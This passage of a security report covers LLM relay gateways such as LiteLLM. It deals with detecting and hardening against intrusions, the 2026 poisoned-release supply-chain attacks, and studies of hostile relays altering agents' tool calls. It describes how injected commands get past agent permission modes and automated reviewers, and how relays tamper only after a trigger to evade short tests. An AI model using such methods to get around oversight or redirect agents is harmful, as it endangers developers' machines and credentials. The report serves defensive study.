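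The same records would show a redirected upstream address if the operator knows which addresses belong there. They may not show a malicious callback that only changes responses, because it does not need to open its own connection, unlike one that sends prompts to an outsider.

An unexpected process is a strong sign that someone is running programs on the server. Wiz recommends recording which program starts which, since an AI server that opens a command shell deserves attention whatever flaw the intruder used. Scanning the disk is less reliable, because malware can delete its files and keep running in memory, as the miner on Wiz's decoys did after the attackers' code started it and removed its files. That code also sent back a valid reply, so the connection test appeared to succeed. Some gateways normally start tool servers, so their operators need a list of expected programs before alerts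 about unexpected processes are useful.

Dholakia and Jaffer published a query that searches the history of a gateway's database for signs that the SQL injection flaw was exploited. They advise using it if outsiders could reach the gateway while it ran an affected version. An empty result is reassuring only if the history covers that whole period.

Requests can also reveal an attempt before it succeeds. Zenity Labs recommends an alert whenever an outsider sends a request containing an upstream address to LiteLLM's administrative functions or its ordinary chat function. The alert has to cover insiders too for CVE-2026-84377, because any account holder could exploit that vulnerability. Wiz noticed that intruders with the default master key first asked the model only for its name, to find out which provider's access they had gained. Many applications have no reason to ask that question, so searching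 the logs for it takes little effort.

An intruder who has become an administrator may leave changes in the gateway's settings. Obsidian Security advises operators to confirm every administrator account, read all uploaded screening code, and check the callbacks listed in the configuration file. Operators should also compare the installed program with the official release, since an intruder who controls the server can edit the program itself.

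### Intruders who only read

Most of these checks will miss an intruder who only reads data, because reading doesn't change the gateway's settings. On Wiz's decoys, attackers took the master key directly from the running program's memory, which would not have set off an alarm on the files that normally hold passwords. Someone who reads the database through a flaw like CVE-2026-42208 may leave only an entry in the query history.

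To detect this kind of theft, an operator can store a fake cloud or provider key, called a canary credential, next to the real ones and set an alert for any attempt to use it. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that thieves who took canaries from a decoy server tried them within ten seconds on the cheapest text-generating model in Amazon Bedrock.

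Canaries are good at catching thieves who test keys to see which ones work, like these and the ones Amazon recorded. They won't detect an intruder who wants the prompts and never uses the keys. Unusual amounts of outgoing data might expose that intruder, but a gateway sends large amounts of text all day, and the intruder could take very little at a time. An operator who finds that an outsider had administrative access should therefore assume the outsider read everything the gateway held, even if the logs don't show it.

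### Hardening a gateway

Updating LiteLLM to 1.96.2 or later, or to 1.88.6 on the older series, fixes the request check that exposed provider keys. These releases also come after the fixes for the SQL injection flaw and for Obsidian's three. Prompt updates matter because Zenity saw attackers exploit a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure, and Wiz found that attackers often start work as soon as a fix appears in the public code, before the flaw has a CVE number. LiteLLM's developers released the fix for CVE-2026-42208 before they published the security notice, so an operator who waits for a notice before updating may be behind the attackers.

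Network isolation protects a gateway during that delay. If only the company's network can reach it, a stranger cannot try the default key, visit an unfinished installation or exploit a flaw that needs no login. Where outside applications must send requests, the operator can expose the model functions and keep the console and testing functions internal. This would have blocked nearly all of the requests that Zenity Labs recorded, though not the 16 sent to the ordinary chat function. It would not have stopped an employee, or a thief with an employee's key, from exploiting CVE-2026-84377. Operators should also restrict remote logins to the underlying server, which usually run over SSH. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a security specialist who warned, when discussing the server in the Darktrace case, that a gateway exposed through SSH is a control point for a company's AI operations.

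Administrative access needs to be separate from everyday use. Developers should have ordinary keys that can only call models, and the master key should stay out of applications and shared settings files. Few people should be administrators. In current versions of LiteLLM, an administrator can still make the gateway start programs, because that is how it runs some tool servers. Obsidian recommends treating the role as equivalent to control of the whole machine for this reason. The machine's cloud permissions should cover only what the gateway needs, so an intruder who steals its temporary credentials gains little else.

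The best defence against redirection is an allowlist of the providers and internal services that the gateway may contact, enforced by a firewall or another system outside the gateway that blocks everything else. If an upstream address is changed, requests then fail instead of being silently diverted, and users will complain within minutes. The allowlist also stops a diverted test call from delivering a key, and it can prevent an intruder from downloading a miner. It must also block the internal address that issues cloud credentials, unless the gateway needs that address for its own access. Zenity Labs recommends this kind of filtering because LiteLLM's own check did not cover every route.

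An allowlist cannot stop a callback that changes responses from an approved provider, so the operator also needs to monitor the gateway's configuration. A separate machine should hold an approved copy of the settings, automatically compare the running gateway with it, and store the logs, because an intruder who controls the gateway can alter anything stored on it. The comparison should cover upstream addresses, callbacks, screening code, administrator accounts and program files, and the operator should investigate any difference.

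Some responses should also be automatic. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI agent carried out 94 actions on an Amazon decoy in under 13 minutes. Many teams take longer than that to read an alert. A rule that disconnects the gateway when it opens an unexpected shell could limit the damage, though false alarms would occasionally cause an outage.

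An operator who confirms a takeover should first take the gateway offline, then save its logs and memory before rebuilding it from a clean copy of the software and the approved settings. The operator should replace the provider keys, the master key and the database and tool passwords only after the rebuild. The operator should also tell users about the takeover so that they can replace any credentials they sent through the gateway.

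## Poisoned releases of relay software and how to keep them out

Updating a gateway promptly closes known flaws, but an update can also be malicious. On the morning of 21 October 2026, the newest version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, contained credential-stealing code that an attacker had added and published through LiteLLM's own channels. Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 had carried similar code in March. A strong master key and a closed network do not keep out a poisoned release, because the operator installs the attacker's code as an ordinary update.

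Most people either use the program pip to install LiteLLM from PyPI, Python's public package index, or run a Docker image, which bundles LiteLLM with everything it needs. Many never run a gateway, since LiteLLM is also a library that developers build into other software. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month. According to Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* (2026), LiteLLM is present in 36 per cent of cloud environments.

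### March: a security scanner and a stolen token

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically as part of every build. On 19 March a hacking group called TeamPCP used one of the Trivy project's service accounts to publish a malicious version, as BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's automated build service. A tag is a movable label for a version of the code, so projects that requested an older version by its tag received the malicious one.

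The altered scanner copied credentials from the build machine and sent them to a domain that looked like a misspelling of Aqua Security's. Trend Micro, citing a CrowdStrike analysis, notes that the real scan still ran afterwards and produced its normal output. A developer reading the build log would have seen nothing wrong.

The credentials exposed through Trivy included the token that LiteLLM used to upload new versions to PyPI. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the Python community's advisory, confirms this link, but the exact route is still uncertain. LiteLLM's tests on the build service CircleCI seemed the likely route because they installed Trivy without specifying a version, but every run BoostSecurity sampled from the logs had used the last clean version. Google's entry in GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026), a public record of malicious packages, refers instead to a scan in a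 GitHub workflow.

On 24 March the attackers used the token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 straight to PyPI. They didn't have to alter LiteLLM's public source code, and BoostSecurity found no tags on GitHub that matched the two releases.

### Why the malware ran without LiteLLM

HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that the gateway module in both versions contained malicious code that ran when a program loaded the module. Version 1.82.8 was far more dangerous because it also contained a startup file, litellm_init.pth.

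Pip installs packages into a shared folder called site-packages. Each time Python starts, it reads every file in that folder whose name ends in ".pth" before running the user's program. These files normally list other folders where Python should look for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". A package can therefore use a .pth file to run its own code in every Python program that uses the same folder. Someone who had installed LiteLLM version 1.82.8 only because another tool required it, and never used it, was infected the next time any Python program started.

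The code collected SSH keys (which give access to remote servers), cloud credentials, API keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It also took secrets from Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reported that the code spread through Kubernetes clusters.

### How people noticed, and how long it took

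The startup file also led to the discovery of the March attack. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware launched a second Python process, which read the startup file and launched a third, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. A user named McMahon traced the crash to the newly installed package and published the findings on FutureSearch's site. Within an hour, the news reached several large forums. An automated scanner run by the OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, flagged version 1.82.8 at 11:15 UTC.

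The attackers' mistake probably shortened the attack. Version 1.82.7 had no startup file to cause a crash, and FutureSearch didn't add that version to the warning until 12:30.

Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says that version 1.82.7 went up at 10:39 UTC and that PyPI quarantined the packages, blocking downloads, about 40 minutes later. Wiz says they were available for nearly three hours, from about 8:30 to 11:25, and Snyk also estimates about three hours. The accounts differ mainly on the start time, by about two hours. The longer period is safer for checking old installation logs, because searching two more hours takes little effort.

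Users who looked for confirmation on LiteLLM's GitHub page would have been misled. At 13:03 FutureSearch recorded that the owner's account had closed the public report as "not planned" and that hundreds of bots were flooding the discussion. The attackers had taken over a maintainer's account, and BoostSecurity says this also exposed 70 private repositories. During such an attack, PyPI and independent researchers may be more reliable sources than the project's own page.

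### What became of the March credentials

The stolen data was still a problem in August, when the security company CloudSEK published a study of it. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* described the data as leaked online.

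Not all of those 2,500 organisations are confirmed victims of the LiteLLM compromise. Corgea, a security vendor, notes that some may never have installed LiteLLM directly, and that the study doesn't show that thieves successfully used every credential. The figures are better evidence that a package available for a few hours can leave criminals with working credentials for months.

Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The charges don't make the stolen credentials safe, since other people may have copies.

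### October: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after March. It released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March from what Dholakia and Jaffer describe as a pipeline with isolated environments and stronger security checks. The October attacker got around these improvements by taking control of the accounts that managed the pipeline. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's account of what happened:

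1. On 27 May, a configuration file went into a public GitHub repository with a master key inside. The key opened the company's copy of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system whose agents proposed changes to code. Staff quickly removed the file from view and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token from it. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so the attacker gained control of every repository. GitHub does not ask for a second login factor when someone uses a token of this type.
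3. The attacker added automated jobs to internal repositories to copy the credentials available to LiteLLM's build system. These included the tokens of two engineers who could approve changes.
4. The attacker tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. The approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn the rules off.
5. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. LiteLLM's genuine pipeline then built and published version 1.107.0.

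Revoking the master key at any time in the four months before 10 October would have broken this chain. A GitHub token with fewer permissions would also have broken it, and agents that only propose changes don't need owner permissions.

That week, LiteLLM had also temporarily suspended a third safeguard, which requires a special account tied to a physical device in its office to approve each release. Any two engineers could start and approve a release instead, so that the company could publish fixes more often. Wang notes that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the device requirement, but that this would have left a conspicuous entry in the audit log. The attacker had already taken that risk in step 4. Alerting staff whenever someone disabled a repository's protection might have let them stop the release.

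### What version 1.107.0 did

The October malware started in much the same way as the March one. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found three files added to the package. The first, cook.pth, was a one-line startup file that loaded the second, cook.py, which stole credentials. The third, sitecustomize.py, opened a backdoor. Python looks for a file with that name at every start so that administrators can adjust its settings. Once an hour, the backdoor ran the credential stealer again, then downloaded and ran whatever code the attacker had supplied.

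The stealer collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers, and tokens for AI developer tools. It also took the provider keys from a LiteLLM gateway's database. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on cloud servers the stealer also requested the temporary credentials that the cloud company issues to the machine. An operator could therefore lose access to the cloud account even without having stored a cloud password on the server.

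Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00. The Docker images stayed up for almost an hour after the PyPI removal, partly because staff had to wake the people with access to that registry. The security company Socket published its warning, *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), at 13:41, while the images were still available.

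Martin reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package. The number of infected computers is uncertain because automated systems may download a package repeatedly or store it without installing it. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, when Martin's article appeared.

Wiz found that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud logins could reach, which is the usual first step in reselling AI access. Nobody has publicly identified the October attacker, and the similar malware is not enough to attribute the attack to TeamPCP.

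### Defences for people who install the software

The table shows whether each common defence would have kept the poisoned releases out if someone had already been using it.

| Defence | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with hashes | Yes | Yes |
| Delay before adopting a release | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison of the package with its source | Yes | Yes |
| Dependency inventory | No | No |
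| Short-lived publishing credentials | Yes, on the route the attackers took | No |
| Build provenance attestations | Yes, if users required them | No |
| Isolated build systems | Probably | No |

**Pinned versions with hashes.** Pinning a dependency means naming one exact version, so an automatic build doesn't fetch the newest one. A project can also record each file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, and have pip reject any file that doesn't match. In March the official LiteLLM Docker image was unaffected because its build pinned its packages. In October the PyPI users at risk were those who installed LiteLLM without pinning the version, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the incident report.

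Many users had probably pinned their version or were slow to update. The malicious version, 1.107.0, was on PyPI for 104 minutes. At the download rate in Mozilla.ai's blog, users would download LiteLLM roughly 230,000 times in that period, but Wiz counted only 49,000 downloads of that version. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different months.

Pins have to cover indirect dependencies too, or another package can pull in an unpinned LiteLLM. Docker users need to pin an image by its digest (its hash) rather than by a tag. LiteLLM moves its "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" tags from one image to the next. All three were among the four tags poisoned in October, so even operators who chose "main-stable" for safety received the malware.

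A pin does not show whether the chosen version is safe. Anyone who updated the pin to 1.107.0 at noon on 21 October would have recorded the hash of the malicious package, and every later check would have passed.

**Delaying the adoption of new releases** protects an operator when a pin changes. The operator can set the installer or an internal package server to refuse any version less than, say, a week old. Even a one-day delay would have been enough in both cases, since PyPI removed all three versions within hours. A delay works however the attacker got into the project, but only if somebody else discovers the malware before the delay ends. Automated scanners and security companies inspect new packages without putting them into service, so discovery doesn't depend entirely on other users getting infected first.

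Waiting a week to install a fix for a serious flaw could leave a gateway open to attackers. Operators therefore need a way to exempt security fixes from the delay, with someone examining each package before installation. LiteLLM now releases fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before it publishes them, so users of the public version should install those fixes especially quickly.

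In both attacks, there was a mismatch between the published files and the public code. The March versions had no matching tags on GitHub. In October the tag existed but pointed to code labelled 1.108.0. Singh compared the files one by one and found that the source archive on PyPI matched a later state of the public code, except for five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in genuine releases. The fifth was a single line in the build settings that directed the build tool to include a folder of malicious files. The source archive itself did not contain that folder.

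Someone who compared only the source archive might have missed that one line among the harmless edits. The tampering was easier to spot in the installable package, whose list of contents named three files that were not in the public code. A quick check for new startup files would have caught versions 1.82.8 and 1.107.0, but not 1.82.7, where the malware was in a normal LiteLLM file.

Teams have to do the check before anyone installs the package, and few do it for every update. It would also have failed if the October attacker had added the malware to the public repository, which the owner's token made possible. Other developers might then have noticed the change on GitHub, so the attacker had a reason to keep the code elsewhere.

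**A dependency inventory** lists the packages and versions in each of an organisation's systems. It doesn't block attacks, but it can cut the search for infected machines from days to minutes. It needs to include developers' laptops and temporary build machines, because the startup files infected these as easily as gateways. Many build machines exist for only a few minutes, so the organisation also has to keep a record of past installations. After the March attack, LiteLLM shared scripts written by its users that search GitHub and GitLab build logs for the two poisoned versions.

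### Defences for people who publish it

The remaining defences, which depend on LiteLLM's developers, were much less effective in October, when the attacker could send commands to the release system.

**Short-lived publishing credentials.** In PyPI's version, called trusted publishing, a project registers one automated workflow that may publish its releases. PyPI gives that workflow a credential that expires within minutes, so the project doesn't have to store a permanent token. The March attackers would have found no reusable token to steal, and they could not have uploaded files directly from their own computer. They also controlled a maintainer's account, so they might have looked for another way in.

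According to the Korean summary, LiteLLM moved to a separate release repository and trusted publishing after March. These changes made no difference in October, because the attacker ran the registered workflow itself. Similar limits on the GitHub token on the agent platform would have helped earlier in the attack. If the token had expired after an hour and worked for only one repository, the attacker could not have used it to take over the organisation.

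A **build provenance attestation** is a signed record of how a file was made, including the repository and workflow that produced it. The March packages came from the attackers rather than LiteLLM's build system, so they could not have had a valid attestation. Attestations would have protected users only if LiteLLM had already been publishing them and users' installers had rejected packages without one. After the attack, LiteLLM listed provenance among its plans.

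In October, LiteLLM's pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release, as LiteLLM put it. The signature was genuine, and a provenance record would have been too, because LiteLLM's workflow really had produced the file. Such a record shows where a file came from, but the attacker controlled that workflow. A stricter check could have helped if the record named the exact source code, but the user would have had to compare that code with the public version to catch the malware.

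LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and later switched to "keyless" signing, which ties each signature to the identity of the workflow instead of a stored key. This leaves no key for a thief to copy and use elsewhere, but an attacker who takes over the workflow, as this one did, can still get a valid signature.

**Isolated build systems.** A build runs many outside tools, and each can read any credential in the same environment. A project can run its scanners and tests in one environment and keep the publishing credential in another. This would probably have stopped the March attack, since a malicious scanner can't steal a token from an environment that doesn't contain it, but this is uncertain because evidence of where Trivy took the token from is missing.

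LiteLLM's isolated environments did not stop the October attacker, who could rewrite the build jobs and change what the release system fetched. Isolation would have helped more if it had also covered the agent platform, an experimental tool with access to all of the organisation's code.

Isolation can limit the damage from a poisoned release once a user has installed it. A test machine with no cloud credentials has little to steal, and a firewall that allows only approved destinations stops the malware from sending data to an unknown domain. A running gateway needs its provider keys, so it depends more on the firewall. The firewall may not fully disable the October backdoor, because the backdoor looked up its instructions in a file on GitHub, which many build systems need to reach.

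For an operator with little time, the best choice is pinning versions and waiting before installing new releases. These measures take little effort, would have kept out all three poisoned versions, and don't depend on LiteLLM's accounts being secure.

### After a poisoned installation

An organisation should search for all three versions, including copies in internal package servers and old Docker images, because PyPI removing a version doesn't delete those copies. For the October incident, the search should also cover anyone who started a container from one of the four Docker tags between 11:46 and 14:20 UTC. Customers who used only LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were not affected.

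The Korean summary advises deleting the malicious files before installing version 1.106.2. Installing over them, the usual response to a bad package, is a mistake here because pip is a Python program, and running it on an infected machine starts the malware again. Installing a different version may also leave the backdoor running in memory, along with anything it has downloaded.

Isolating and rebuilding the machine is safer, as after any other takeover. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaffer published hashes of the LiteLLM versions they had checked, so operators can confirm that a replacement is genuine.

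The organisation should immediately disable the exposed credentials from a different computer, because the October attacker was trying stolen logins within hours. It should put new credentials on the affected machine only after the rebuild, because the October malware ran its stealer every hour and would soon have collected any replacements.

LiteLLM advised users to replace every credential that the machine could reach. These include the passwords stored on it, any cloud role the server could use and, on a gateway, the keys issued to users. In October, LiteLLM applied the same rule to itself and began revoking every token for its internal systems and outside vendors, including some that it had no evidence the attacker had taken.

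Replacing credentials doesn't undo what a thief has already done with them. The organisation should look through its cloud records for new accounts, new keys and unexpected requests to list or run AI models. If the infected machine could publish software, the organisation should also check its own recent releases. TeamPCP got from Trivy to LiteLLM through a stolen publishing token, and could have compromised packages published by LiteLLM's users in the same way.

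The October backdoor could run any code the attacker sent, including code to read prompts or change the model's responses. The operator of an infected gateway should therefore also warn everyone whose traffic passed through it during the infection.

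## What a hostile relay can do to the traffic

A relay's traffic is equally exposed whether its operator set out to steal, an intruder broke in or a poisoned update compromised the relay. The table lists the four attack classes that Liu and colleagues define.

| Attack | What enters the relay | What leaves it | What the client can see | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload injection | A tool call from the model | A call to the same tool with different content | A valid call | The attacker's command runs with the developer's permissions |
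| Dependency-targeted injection | A command that installs a genuine package | The same command with the attacker's package name | An ordinary installation from the usual source | Malicious code stays on the machine |
| Conditional delivery | Any tool call | The original call, or an altered one when a trigger is met | Honest behaviour in short tests | The same as for payload injection, against chosen users |
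| Secret exfiltration | Prompts, files, command output and credentials | The same text, unchanged | Nothing unusual | Thieves use the credentials elsewhere |

All four depend on the relay's access to unencrypted traffic, as Xie and colleagues point out, so a relay that can do one can do the others. The list leaves out frauds that save the operator money, such as answering with a cheaper model than the customer paid for.

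### Altered tool calls

In payload injection, the relay keeps the tool's name and the format of the call but changes what the call does. Crosley recounts an example from the paper in which the model returns a shell command that downloads an installer, and the relay replaces the download address with the attacker's. The altered call is still well formed, so a format check wouldn't catch the change. The agent can't compare the call with the model's original because it receives only the relay's version.

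The model cannot reliably detect tampering either. An agent's next request includes a record of the commands it has run, so the model might detect a command it did not issue. But the relay also handles that request and can change the record.

Liu and colleagues cite the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 as an example of large-scale payload injection, because whoever controlled an infected gateway could have rewritten every tool call passing through it. Luo and colleagues treat the incident as a different kind of attack, in which malicious code in the relay software did the damage. Their description fits the known facts better, since the malware stole credentials from the machines it ran on.

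Dependency-targeted injection is payload injection aimed at package installation. For example, the model might return the command "pip install requests", which installs a widely used Python package. The relay swaps two letters, so the agent receives "pip install reqeusts". If an attacker has already registered the misspelt name on PyPI, the agent installs the attacker's package.

The altered command still downloads from PyPI, so a security check that looks only at the download address will allow it. A developer who confirms each command has to spot two transposed letters to catch the change. The package also stays installed, so its code can run in later sessions even after the developer stops using the relay.

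### Tampering only some of the time

A relay that altered every tool call would soon attract attention. With conditional delivery, the relay forwards responses unchanged until a trigger is met. Liu and colleagues list five kinds of trigger: the tool the model calls, words in the conversation, signs of who the user is or how they work, the time, and the number of requests so far.

One relay in a field study began tampering with traffic only after 50 requests, so a customer who tested it with ten would have found nothing wrong. A relay can also target only sessions in which commands are approved automatically, which avoids the users most likely to notice and report a strange command.

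### Copied secrets

In secret exfiltration, the relay forwards every message unchanged and copies any text that looks like a credential. Neither the developer nor the provider can detect this from the traffic. Confirming every tool call doesn't prevent the theft, because the agent doesn't have to run anything for it to succeed.

The forwarded text can include environment variables, the settings that an operating system passes to a program, which often contain passwords. The harm occurs later and somewhere else, when a thief uses a stolen credential. This happened with some of the credentials that Liu and colleagues had planted.

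A relay can copy only the data that passes through it, but it can get at other data by altering a tool call. The altered call can make the agent open a file that it had no reason to read and send the contents to an attacker. Keeping passwords out of the agent's context therefore protects them from simple copying, but not from commands that search the developer's machine for them.

### Whether agents accept an altered call

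To test the attacks on real agents, Liu and colleagues built a research relay called Mine, which they have not released. They connected it to four agent programs (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw) and sent 1,000 requests for each attack class through each program. According to Crosley, the altered call arrived in valid form in 100 per cent of plain payload injections and 99.6 per cent of dependency-targeted ones. None of the four programs checked whether the response matched what the provider had sent.

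These high figures are unsurprising, since the relay only had to get the format right. The test shows that all four programs have the weakness, but it doesn't measure how often an altered command runs.

After a call arrives, the agent may still ask the developer for permission, or a local rule may forbid the command. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, may keep the command from doing harm. The command may also fail, perhaps because it needs a program that the machine doesn't have. Liu and colleagues say that they measured compatibility, not execution.

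### Hidden weaknesses in code that passes its tests

Luo and colleagues traced the effects of altered responses through to the code that the agent produced. They used new-api as the relay and tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The relay changed one field that the agent acts on, and could then have the same model rewrite the rest of the response to match. In the coding experiments, the change introduced a security weakness into the software that the developer had asked for.

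Some of the tasks were real bug reports from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The researchers checked each fix with the project's public tests, which a developer would normally rely on, and with a hidden security check that looked for the planted weakness.

When the relay tampered with responses, 69.0 per cent of the fixes failed the hidden check, compared with 10.5 per cent for honest responses. The sample was small, and the researchers put the plausible range for the higher figure at 57.6 to 77.4 per cent. Of the altered fixes, 51.7 per cent passed the public tests, compared with roughly 60 per cent of honest ones.

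The published figures imply that between about 21 and 51.7 per cent of the fixes both passed their tests and hid a weakness. The share cannot be 69 per cent, because only 51.7 per cent passed at all.

The results on APPS, a collection of programming exercises, are clearer. Tampering only slightly lowered the share of solutions that passed the public tests, from 65.4 to 62.4 per cent. Of the altered solutions that passed, 99.7 per cent contained the hidden weakness, so about 62 per cent of all tasks ended with code that passed the tests but was insecure. None of the unaltered solutions had the weakness.

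The public tests miss the change because they check only whether the program does what the task asked, which an insecure program can still do. In a demonstration with Claude Code, the relay changed one line of a Django fix so that a web page no longer neutralised untrusted text. All the tests passed and the agent reported a verified fix with each of the five models.

The altered line appears in the list of changed lines, where a reviewer who knows Django well might recognise it. Luo and colleagues conclude that nothing a developer routinely inspects, including that list, would reveal the tampering, but their evidence doesn't quite support this because no human reviewers took part. They also acknowledge that an automated monitor could flag some of the edits. Rewriting the rest of the response leaves another trace, because the extra model call roughly doubles the tokens used for that turn.

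The same relay also worked against agents that don't write code. On Agent Security Bench, which gives agents jobs in ten professional roles, it misdirected them on 89.1 per cent of tasks. The figure ranged from 61.9 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4 per cent with MiniMax-M2.5. On AgentDojo, whose tasks include banking and travel, the attack succeeded in 72.5 per cent of cases. Agents there still completed 50.3 per cent of the users' own tasks, and users whose tasks are completed have less reason to look for a problem.

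### Four coding agents and their permission modes

Fu and colleagues tested whether coding agents would stop a malicious tool call before running it. They wrote 400 such calls by hand, 100 for each of four purposes: running malicious code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and tampering with a project's dependencies. Most were shell commands, and the others created or edited files.

The researchers recorded an agent working normally on a task, then replayed the recorded responses through their own relay, which inserted one malicious call at a random point. Because the replayed responses were the same each time, any difference in the agent's behaviour came from the inserted call and not from the model's usual variation. They used three bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems in open-source projects, for a total of 1,200 runs per configuration.

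They also varied how well the relay disguised the call. In the crudest version, the relay replaced the whole response. In others, it added the call to the genuine response, rewrote the explanation to match, or regenerated everything so that the change wasn't visible.

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode stopped none of the calls at any level of disguise. This first comparison used each agent's most permissive mode, which exists to run commands without asking, so the result was almost inevitable. The 1,200 runs repeatedly tested the absence of the same check. The results for more restrictive settings are more informative:

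- **Claude Code** stopped no calls in plan mode, in the mode that accepts file edits automatically, or in auto mode, where an automated reviewer screens actions.
- **Codex** stopped none in its Auto mode.
- **Cursor** stopped none in Auto-review mode.
- **OpenCode** stopped none in Plan mode with its normal settings.

Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to let the agent read files without changing anything. Fu and colleagues found that it enforces this through instructions to the model, which had no effect on the relay's call because the call didn't come from the model. The automated reviewers are vulnerable because an agent sends its review requests through the same relay as everything else, which gives a hostile relay a chance to change the verdict.

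Changing the model didn't help either. The researchers tested the crudest form of injection on Claude Code running with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus, and none of the combinations stopped an injected call. Task success fell by only 0.91 percentage points with the two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with the other two, so someone who checked only whether the agent had finished the job would probably not have noticed the attack.

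In one run, the agent was fixing a rule in SQLFluff, a program that checks database code. The relay inserted an unrelated command to download and run a script. The agent ran the command without triggering a review.

A 0 per cent blocking rate means that the agents' own safeguards never intervened, though a command could still run and fail to achieve its purpose. Fu and colleagues also added an approved list and a separate AI reviewer, which was reached without going through the relay, and these stopped some of the calls.

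### Why a well-trained model doesn't prevent this

Luo and colleagues compared prompt injection, which a model's safety training can resist, with changes a relay makes to the response after the model has answered. On ASB, prompt injection succeeded in 42.6 per cent of cases when the instructions were in the prompt and in 28.1 per cent when they were in material the agent read while working. Altering the response succeeded in 89.1 per cent of cases.

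The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because only the prompt injection has to get the model to follow its instructions. The gap shows how little the model's training protects against a relay, but it is not a general ranking of the two attacks.

Defences against prompt injection have a similar problem. Some separate untrusted text from the user's instructions so that the model won't follow it, but here the model has received no hostile text. Others check each tool call for signs of harm and may catch a crude command, but a misspelt package name or a plausible line of code can look like ordinary work. To verify that a call is genuine, the agent needs evidence of where it came from. Luo and colleagues propose provider signatures to supply that evidence.

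Training is more likely to help when the relay changes the request instead of the response, because the model reads the altered text and can refuse. Luo and colleagues also tested altered requests. The relay misdirected agents on 98.9 per cent of ASB tasks, but on APPS none of the solutions contained the hidden weakness. An attacker who finds that a model resists altered requests can alter its responses instead.

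### How far the laboratory results apply to real users

All of these success rates describe what happens when a relay tampers with traffic. A customer's chance of being harmed also depends on how many relays tamper, and Liu and colleagues caught only a small minority doing so.

Permission prompts are the main protection that the experiments left out. By default, Claude Code has traditionally asked the user before running a command or changing a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Fu and colleagues excluded this mode because it would have brought human decisions into an automated test, so their results don't apply directly to a developer who reads each command and rejects the suspicious ones.

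Few developers seem to catch dangerous commands reliably when asked to approve them. Hyrax summarises a test by Anthropic in which people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, probably because they had stopped paying attention. On these figures, permission prompts would let most altered commands through, and a relay's commands could be harder to catch than those in the test because the relay can supply a convincing explanation for each one.

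Anthropic's automated reviewer did much better, blocking 89 per cent of the same commands. In August 2026 Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode, which uses this reviewer, would become the default on several subscription plans. The 89 per cent seems hard to reconcile with the 0 per cent that Fu and colleagues recorded for auto mode, but the relay in the middle may explain much of the difference. A reviewer is only useful if its verdict reaches the agent unchanged, so customers of a hostile relay can't count on that rate. Many of them may also not have auto mode on, since Hyrax notes that it remains optional for people who use Claude through the API.

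It is also unclear how many people let their agents run unattended. Fu and colleagues think most users do, and the sessions on the decoy relays fit that view. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reports an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code fully auto-approved only about 20 per cent of their sessions, though experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Neither source gives a good estimate for relay customers, because the decoy sessions came from an unusual group and Anthropic's figure covers its own users in general.

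A sandbox could greatly reduce the harm from an altered shell command. If the agent can't read the developer's passwords or contact unknown addresses, a command that tries to steal the passwords will fail. But the developer has to configure access for each new tool, and some people turn the protection off.

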